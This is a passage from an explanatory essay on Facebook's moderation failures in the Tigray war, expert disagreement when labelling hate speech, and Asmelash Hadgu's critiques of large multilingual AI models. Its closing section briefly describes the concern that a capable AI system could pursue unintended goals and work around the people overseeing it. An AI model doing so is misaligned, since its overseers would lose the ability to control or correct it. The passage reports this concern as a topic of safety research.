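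Claims about the war as a whole go much further than these cases. DAIR writes that failures of moderation "resulted in the murder of civilians". Nuredin Ali, who led the institute's research on wartime moderation, proposes a mechanism in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (2026). People may ignore one violent post, but when they see many, violence begins to seem normal and the people targeted begin to seem dangerous. Tigrayans whom Amnesty interviewed described this change in colleagues and neighbours. The mechanism is plausible, and scholars of genocide have described similar ones, but Ali notes that research on the platforms' role remains scarce. Amnesty concludes that Meta "contributed" to abuses, which requires less proof than the claim that people would have lived if Facebook had acted.

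Armies did most of the killing in Tigray, and the siege caused hunger and disease. Soldiers under orders did not need Facebook posts to know whom to fight, and the internet shutdown meant that few people inside Tigray could read them. The shutdown matters less for people elsewhere in Ethiopia. Meareg lived in Amhara and Itsay in Oromia, where Facebook was available and Tigrayans were a minority among people reading about them. If moderation could have saved lives, it would mostly have been in places like these. Even there, the government was arresting Tigrayans because of their ethnicity, and officials were repeating the language of the posts outside Facebook.

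A commission of experts appointed by the United Nations reached a similar position in 2023, finding that online hate speech had stoked tensions and made people targets, and recommending an independent investigation of how far such speech had contributed to violence. Amnesty presents its own report as that investigation. The report's interviews and documents are valuable, but Amnesty has a stake in the dispute because one of the claimants worked for it. Amnesty also had no access to the records that would show how many people saw a post because Facebook recommended it.

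Removing more posts quickly and carelessly could also have silenced witnesses. Ethiopian media hardly covered the areas at war, so people relied on Facebook for news of them. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, considered an Ethiopian post containing unverified claims that civilians had committed atrocities. Meta had deleted the post and then restored it. The Board told Meta to delete it again because such claims can provoke violence, but added that true reports of atrocities can save lives. Removing posts fairly would also have been hard. Abbink argues that false information about the war came first from the TPLF and its sympathisers, and later, to a lesser extent, from the government's side. Lucy Kassa and Fisseha Tekle both say that each side attacked them when they reported on its abuses.

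Twitter took its own measures in Ethiopia during the war, but its experience doesn't resolve the question. Tech Policy Press, a site that covers technology and democracy, titled its January 2022 analysis of those measures "How Twitter’s Ethiopia Interventions May (Not) Have Worked".

### Failures that better software would not have fixed

In Meareg's case, software was only part of the problem. A good Amharic classifier might have found the first post on 9 October, before anyone complained, or moved it to the front of the review queue. But Abrham reported the posts himself, and Facebook's handling of reports failed between 14 October and 3 November. Someone at the company only had to read the posts, and once someone did, Facebook agreed that they broke its rules.

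Others had the same experience. Fisseha Tekle reported posts about himself and received either no answer or, after a long wait, a message saying the posts did not violate the rules. A member of Meta's Trusted Partner programme, which lets selected local organisations contact the company directly, described Meta's staff as extremely slow and too far from events to know what would provoke violence. According to Gathimba, another partner recalled being told that Facebook was not an "arbiter of truth". When moderators at Sama noticed a new insult for Tigrayans, they told a quality analyst, who passed it on to specialists in Ireland. A former moderator told Amnesty that an answer could take months.

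Money and priorities also played a part. Facebook could have limited the spread of dubious posts without deleting them, which its staff called "soft actions". In one leaked document, an employee wrote that Mark Zuckerberg did not want to apply these broadly and would not accept a material loss in "meaningful social interactions", the company's measure of how much users comment and share. The same document lists Ethiopia as a place for temporary experiments. Gathimba sees soft actions as a way for Facebook to avoid deleting posts, but the employee's account suggests the company was reluctant to use even these widely. Limiting how far any post can spread requires little knowledge of Amharic, so language technology was not an obstacle.

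Software and staffing are partly connected, however. In interviews by Shahid and colleagues, specialists said that companies try to send posts to moderators who know the language but often fail because their software misidentifies low-resource languages. They also said companies have always underfunded labelling for "less profitable regions". One who had worked at a social media company recalled that it had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. The tool that Lesan and DAIR planned would have identified Ethiopian languages as well as hateful posts, and identifying the language might have helped reports like Abrham's reach someone who could read them.

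### How experts labelled posts about the war

Even moderators who know the language may disagree about what a post means. Ali and his DAIR colleagues studied such disagreements in *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, a paper for the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They collected 5.5 million Twitter posts about the war through a keyword search. Seven people who knew about the war, including journalists, activists and a former moderator, then spent four months labelling a sample, using rules the researchers had adapted from Twitter's own policies on hate and violence.

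*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) reports that annotators at first disagreed about 71% of the posts. The researchers then held meetings in which annotators explained their labels and tried to agree, and disagreement fell to 40%. Of the labels that a majority vote would have produced, 51% differed from those reached through deliberation.

The researchers had chosen the annotators for their expertise. If the percentages apply to all 340 posts in the sample, the annotators disagreed about roughly 241 posts before the meetings and still disagreed about 136 after them.

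Sometimes one annotator understood a post that another did not. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms failed to adequately moderate genocidal content during Tigray war* describes an Amharic post that translates as "Clean the cockroaches". An annotator who had been in Tigray during the blackout did not see its significance. Another, who lived abroad and had spent the war archiving hateful posts, immediately recognised "cockroaches" as a word the government and its allies used for Tigrayans. Coming from the region was not enough to recognise such language, because the blackout had kept people there from seeing how others were talking about them.

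The word *Woyane* shows how such a disagreement can affect a classifier. Ali explains that it means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, while Eritreans and other Ethiopians may use it for the TPLF. Some people also use it for Tigrayans in general. A post that reads "Woyane are a disease" would be a harsh political opinion, which a platform may allow, if the writer meant the party, but it would dehumanise an ethnic group and break the rules if the writer meant Tigrayans.

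Suppose three of the seven annotators label this post hateful and four label it harmless. If developers train a classifier on all seven labels, the score that best fits them is 3/7, or about 0.43, and a platform could send posts with scores in that range to a human reviewer. If the developers keep only the majority label, the classifier scores the post near zero, and similar posts stay up without review. If the annotators deliberate first, they might discover that the writer's other posts are about Tigrayan civilians. All seven would then label the post hateful, and the classifier would score it near one.

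This complicates Hadgu's remedy. Lesan's work on dialects would help with words that differ from place to place. But Tigrinya is spoken in both Tigray and Eritrea, and *Woyane* can mean different things in each, so even a tool made only for Tigrinya has to distinguish between communities. Its developers would need annotators from each community and a way to settle disagreements that doesn't rely only on a majority vote.

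Moderators would also need time, though perhaps less per post than one might expect. The annotators labelled 55 posts a week, and the researchers wanted this to take no more than an hour, or about 65 seconds a post. Sama's moderators had 50 to 55 seconds. The number of posts differed more, since at that pace a moderator on an eight-hour shift would get through more than 500 and have no time to discuss any of them. Deliberation is also slow. At 340 posts every four months, a team of seven would need almost twelve years to label 12,000, about the number used to train the smaller models in the Tigrinya benchmark. A large company could hire many full-time teams, or reserve deliberation for the posts on which annotators disagree.

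The 15 commercial moderators whom Ali and his colleagues interviewed described a different process. They all worked for the same outsourcing company, which settled disagreements by majority vote. They said the largest ethnic or gender group always won, whether or not it was right. Managers sometimes gave them posts in languages or dialects they did not know, and the platform's representatives usually made the final decision. In a war between ethnic groups, these votes could reproduce the majority's prejudices in the labels, and a classifier trained on those labels would apply the same prejudices to millions of posts.

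Deliberation led the study's annotators to agree more, but they could still be wrong when they agreed, and in some cases a single annotator persuaded the others. The sample was small and came from Twitter, so the percentages may not hold for Facebook, where the posts about Meareg appeared. The finding that experts often disagree is less likely to depend on the platform, because ambiguous words and hidden references occur on both.

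Ali recommends that platforms hire moderators who speak different dialects of the same language, stop punishing moderators who question a decision, set standards for outsourcing companies, and publish yearly reports on moderation in each country, as they already do in the European Union. Only hiring dialect speakers overlaps with Hadgu's proposals. The others concern how companies treat moderators. Ali accepts that platforms may never manage to remove every harmful post.

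### The warning of 2025 and the fighting of 2026

By April 2025, DAIR's Social Media Harms Team was warning that a war between Ethiopia and Eritrea was approaching and that platforms were spreading calls for it. The team saw "an acceleration of the same type of warmongering" that it had recorded in 2020. Its clearest example was a Facebook video, viewed 251,000 times, in which a known supporter of the Eritrean government threatened to "turn Tigray into dust". DAIR also wrote that such posts were "exponentially growing" on TikTok, X and YouTube, but gave no counts over time.

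The fighting that broke out in September 2026 was between federal and Tigrayan forces, with Eritrea accused of funding the Tigrayan side's coalition. DAIR was right that the peace was fragile, but it had warned of a different war, one between two states in which Eritrea's supporters were threatening Tigray. The outbreak of fighting is not evidence that social media posts caused it. It is still unclear whether platforms have moderated posts about the new fighting any better than they did in 2021.

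## From platform moderation to AI safety

Hadgu's other public writing is about translation, transcription and chatbots, but he reasons much as he does in his complaint about Facebook. A company announces that one system works for everyone. People then trust it with jobs it can't do, and the first to suffer are those whose languages or voices the company never tested. Abrham Meareg similarly relied on a reporting system that took four weeks to answer him. Hadgu has not set this out as a theory of AI safety, so readers have to piece it together from a paper, an opinion article, and a few talks and interviews.

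### The paper on harmful hype

In 2022 Meta released NLLB-200, the translation model of its No Language Left Behind project, and promised "high-quality results" in 55 African languages. Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru objected in *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that such announcements give the impression that Meta has nearly solved translation for 200 languages, though Meta did not claim this outright. Paul Azunre co-founded Ghana NLP, which builds language tools for Ghana, so he and Hadgu both compete with the companies they criticise.

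They describe two harms. Speakers get a poor tool that its maker advertises as good. Local companies lose funding because a funder who thinks Meta has solved the problem sees no reason to pay a start-up to work on it.

Their evidence on quality starts with Meta's training data. About half of the Amharic sentences in its English–Amharic collection came with a web address, and eight websites supplied a fifth of those, almost 1.6 million sentences. Hadgu and his co-authors found no Amharic written by people on these sites and inferred that software such as Google Translate had produced it. If they are right, Meta's model was trained to produce another program's Amharic. Lesan's back-translation also uses machine-made text, but only as input. A second check found that only 1.2% of the sentences labelled Amharic, 2% of those labelled Tigrinya and 3.2% of those labelled Afaan Oromo were in the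 wrong language.

They also questioned FLORES-200, the test set on which Meta reported its main results. Its English side mentions Trafalgar Square, Harvard Law School and Turkish Airlines but hardly any people or places that matter locally, so a high score is little evidence that a model translates Ethiopian news well. When they put five of its Amharic sentences through Google Translate, the output matched the test set's English word for word. They suspect that Meta's translators had started from Google's output, a shortcut they had seen their own annotators take. Five examples are too few to show how common this was, and Google's system may have been trained on the same public sentences.

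They tested Meta's model itself on Twi, a language of Ghana, against Google and Khaya, Azunre's translator. The scores are BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, out of 100. Meta's model has two settings for Twi dialects, labeled "Akan" and "Twi", although both dialects are Twi and belong to the Akan people.

| Test | Khaya | Google | Meta ("Akan") | Meta ("Twi") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
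| English to Twi, everyday speech | 15.2 | 15.6 | 1.71 | 8.12 |
| Twi to English, everyday speech | 29.7 | 28.0 | 6.90 | 2.95 |
| English to Twi, news | 8.47 | 8.62 | 6.10 | 7.02 |
| Twi to English, news | 8.30 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 8.38 |

Meta's scores on everyday speech are bad enough to justify the complaint about its advertising, although the team tested only a compressed version with 600 million parameters. The table gives much weaker support to the claim that large companies' tools are often "provably inferior" to local ones, because Google beat Khaya in three of the four tests and the everyday speech came from a collection that Azunre had helped create.

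Hadgu and colleagues give no measurements to support their claim about money. They first write that hype "siphons resources" from local groups and later call reduced investment "one potential outcome", without naming a funder who withdrew. In Lifeboat Foundation's *This company is building AI for African languages*, Hadgu gives other reasons why investors ignore African language start-ups: the small market, a lack of political support and poor internet infrastructure. All of these would deter investors even if Meta had announced nothing.

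Interest from large companies has recently brought in some money. According to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026), the Masakhane African Languages Hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications for grants of up to $250,000, in a programme with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org. Microsoft lists Amharic among the languages covered. The grants total at most $6.5 million, and about 97% of applicants got nothing. In *Reframing Impact Linguistic Diversity*, Chair (2026) recalls that people who brought up AI in Africa before the pandemic were "laughed out of rooms", and advises anyone puzzled by the new enthusiasm to follow the money.

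Meta's model has also been useful outside the company. *AfriNLLB* (2026) used it as the base for smaller, open translation models covering ten African languages, including Amharic. Hadgu is more critical of this kind of openness. In *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI*, slides for a United Nations conference, he alleges that companies used test data for training, trained on text they had no licence to use, and failed to credit HornMT, a test set he had published with two colleagues. He argues that local groups release data and large companies reuse it to strengthen their own position.

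### From transcription errors to federal workers

In 2025 Hadgu and Gebru applied the argument to the US government in the Scientific American article *Replacing Federal Workers with Chatbots Would Be a Dystopian Nightmare*. The Trump administration wanted to use generative AI to replace "the human workforce with machines", in one official's words. Hadgu and Gebru argued against this by citing the failures of Whisper, the OpenAI speech-recognition model included in some versions of ChatGPT.

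Researchers at four universities had found that Whisper sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke. When one speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added a "terror knife" and killings. Another speaker mentioned two girls and a lady, and Whisper added that they were Black. Older systems got words wrong and misspelled them, but they didn't invent long, fluent passages, which are harder for a reader to notice than a misspelling.

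Hadgu and Gebru blame the combination of two jobs. Whisper matches text to sound, and it also predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In symbols, it gives a transcript *y* of a recording *x* the probability

P(*y*|*x*) = P(*y*₁|*x*) × P(*y*₂|*y*₁, *x*) × P(*y*₃|*y*₁, *y*₂, *x*) × …

Each token therefore depends on both the recording and the tokens already written. When a speaker pauses or mumbles, the recording provides little information, and the model may write whatever usually follows the words so far. Because an invented word becomes context for the next word, the transcript of a sentence about an umbrella can end up describing a murder.

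This explanation is plausible, but next-token prediction can't be the whole cause of the inventions. Translation models like Lesan's normally write one token at a time too, and older speech recognisers also used models of likely word sequences to choose between words that sound alike. Hadgu and Gebru's point about training data is more convincing. OpenAI trained Whisper on a huge, messy collection without precise alignment between sound and text, while earlier developers used carefully matched recordings and transcripts. However, Hadgu and Gebru cite no experiment that separates the two causes. Whisper is also an odd example of "one model for everything", since it only handles speech.

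They call OpenAI's statement that Whisper approaches human accuracy "demonstrably false", because people don't make up passages when they transcribe. But a model can have the same average error rate as a human and still make errors no human would. Suppose it transcribes 1,000 clips of 20 words each and adds an invented ten-word sentence to ten of them. Those 100 extra words raise its error rate by only half a percentage point, though any of those sentences could accuse someone of a crime. The most important cases are hard to see in an average, as they are in Facebook's proactive rate.

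The inference from Whisper to the civil service is much weaker. Hadgu and Gebru reason that if these methods fail at transcription, a well-defined task that most English speakers find easy, they will do worse at the varied work of federal employees. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for AI models, but failure at one task is poor evidence of failure at another. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), GPT-5 answered about four in five doctoral-level engineering questions correctly. Its successor, GPT-5.2, did badly at writing out Tigrinya numbers.

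Hadgu and Gebru also wrote that a tool that supposedly does everything "won't be able to do anything well". By 2026 that was wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a single model that writes software, operates computers and carries out long office tasks, and that also improves on its predecessor in mathematics and science. Federal employees do some of this work. Bowman (2021) had already warned, in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, that researchers who resist hype can understate what language models can do.

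Hadgu and Gebru's conclusion about federal workers could still be right for other reasons. A model might handle most of a caseworker's tasks well but sometimes cancel a pension by mistake. Whether replacing the caseworker is dangerous then depends on how often the model errs compared with the caseworker, whether anyone notices, and how quickly the pensioner gets the money back. Hadgu and Gebru give no error rates for models or caseworkers. Their opening scene, in which a chatbot cancels all of a caller's future payments, is imaginary. In the uses they report, such as drafting talking points and writing code, an employee can check the result.

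### Reliability in languages that few people test

Hadgu's case is much stronger on testing. In DW's *Bridging the AI language gap in Africa and beyond* (2023), he said that Lesan understands the limits of its small system, while a "single, gigantic model for all languages" is "almost impossible to audit". Lesan's evaluators had six translation directions to check, whereas a model for 200 languages has 39,800 (200 × 199). Testing 200 separate tools would take just as many native speakers as testing one model for all 200 languages, but under Hadgu's approach each tool's team would already include some.

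In a 2025 ZDNET interview, reposted by Jikguard as *AI for the world, or just the West?* (2025), Hadgu criticised OpenAI for putting English first and assuming that "other languages will catch up". He also called ChatGPT "utterly broken" in Amharic and Tigrinya. That was too sweeping, since GPT-4o classified Tigrinya text far better than chance on the TiALD benchmark, though writing the language is a harder task.

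In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested 53 models in 30 languages by having them translate English sentences into another language and back, then checking how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality closely followed the language's share of a large public archive of web pages, with a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. Quality was much lower for languages with little text, though the gap slowly narrowed with successive models.

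The models also had to spot grammatical errors. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the models' mistakes were accepting faulty sentences. Linguists had picked the sentences that current models found hardest, so the score exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary text. Even so, a model that writes a language fluently may be poor at judging it. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language company RWS, say this affects moderation outside English, among other jobs.

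Similar average scores can also hide problems. In the Iranian exams, models did about as well in Persian as in English overall, but up to a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong when the language changed. The researchers ran each question only once, so some of these switches may be random variation that would also appear if a question were repeated in the same language.

Safety research depends on which languages have tests. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* ranks African languages by their readiness for safety benchmarks, and puts every language missing from FLORES-200 except Nigerian Pidgin in the lowest group. FLORES-200, which Hadgu and his co-authors criticised, now helps determine which languages come first. This fits the warning in his slides that large companies' results become "the de facto standard".

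A model's performance can be uneven even within one language, such as Tigrinya. In *Tigrinya Number Verbalization*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 37 of 50 ordinary numbers correctly but only two of ten times of day. The models' makers do not officially claim to support Tigrinya, so they have not exaggerated what the models can do in it. But a government office that used such a model to give Tigrinya speakers their appointment times would be relying on it in a language its maker does not claim to support.

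### The Huniki Federation

Hadgu's practical alternative is the Huniki Federation, a group of language technology start-ups that DAIR is helping to set up. According to DAIR's *Huniki Federation*, members can share data and resources and look for clients together while staying independent, but they must obtain their data ethically. Customers would reach all the members' tools through one interface, running on a small purpose-built data centre. The page shows the logos of Lesan, Khaya AI, Ghana NLP, Lelapa, Algorine and DAIR.

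The federation is still at an early stage. It was finalising its membership rules when the MacArthur Foundation profiled DAIR. The foundation has given DAIR $2.25 million since 2023. Huniki advertises translation, speech recognition, custom models and benchmarking under the slogan "Outperform the mega-models", but publishes no test results on its website. Independent tests would be more persuasive than the federation's own, because its members sell the tools.

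Huniki's motto is "Many Models for Many People", but one model can cover several languages. Lelapa, a South African member, trains a small model on five African languages plus English and French, according to TechCabal's *23 startups laying the groundwork for Africa’s AI growth*, and Khaya covers more than 30 languages. The federation seems to care more about who owns the tools, who gets paid and who checks the data than about how many languages a model handles. Its approach is close to the mixture of multilingual models and local data that did well in tests of hate-speech detection.

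Hadgu also has plans for people poorly served by text-based tools. His parents live in Tigray and speak Tigrinya, while his son is growing up in Berlin and will probably prefer English. Rebernik's *Timnit Gebru* describes how Hadgu, Gebru and DAIR's research director, Alex Hanna, are exploring an "Internet for our Elders", which would use speech and translation to let grandparents pass on stories.

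Gebru draws the connection with the war more openly than Hadgu does. The MacArthur Foundation traces both her model for DAIR and the inspiration for Huniki to what she saw poorly supervised American platforms do to her communities during the war. Neither the paper on hype nor the *Scientific American* article mentions the war. Hadgu comes closer in the abstract of a Cambridge talk, *Navigating the AI Hype* (2023), where he suggests that language technology could "promote peaceful coexistence" by helping people communicate across languages.

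### Loss of control

Hadgu does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI systems escaping human control or causing human extinction. DAIR mentions his keynote at a symposium held alongside the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, but has not published what he said there. Gebru's opinions on these risks are not evidence of his.

Safety researchers who put loss of control first worry that a very capable system could pursue goals its developers did not intend and work around the people overseeing it. They prioritize this risk because it could affect everyone and might be irreversible, so even a small chance would matter. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

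The two concerns compete for money and attention, but they are compatible. Hadgu worries that systems do less than their makers claim, while these researchers worry about systems too capable for their makers to control. The same model can fall short of its maker's claims in one task or language and be hard to control in another. The line about doing nothing well does contradict the researchers' concern, because a model that could do nothing well would be unlikely to escape anyone's control. Huniki would not make the largest models safer, since other companies would go on building them. But both sides want some of the same testing. A developer that checks only in English whether its model refuses dangerous requests does not know whether it refuses them in Tigrinya.
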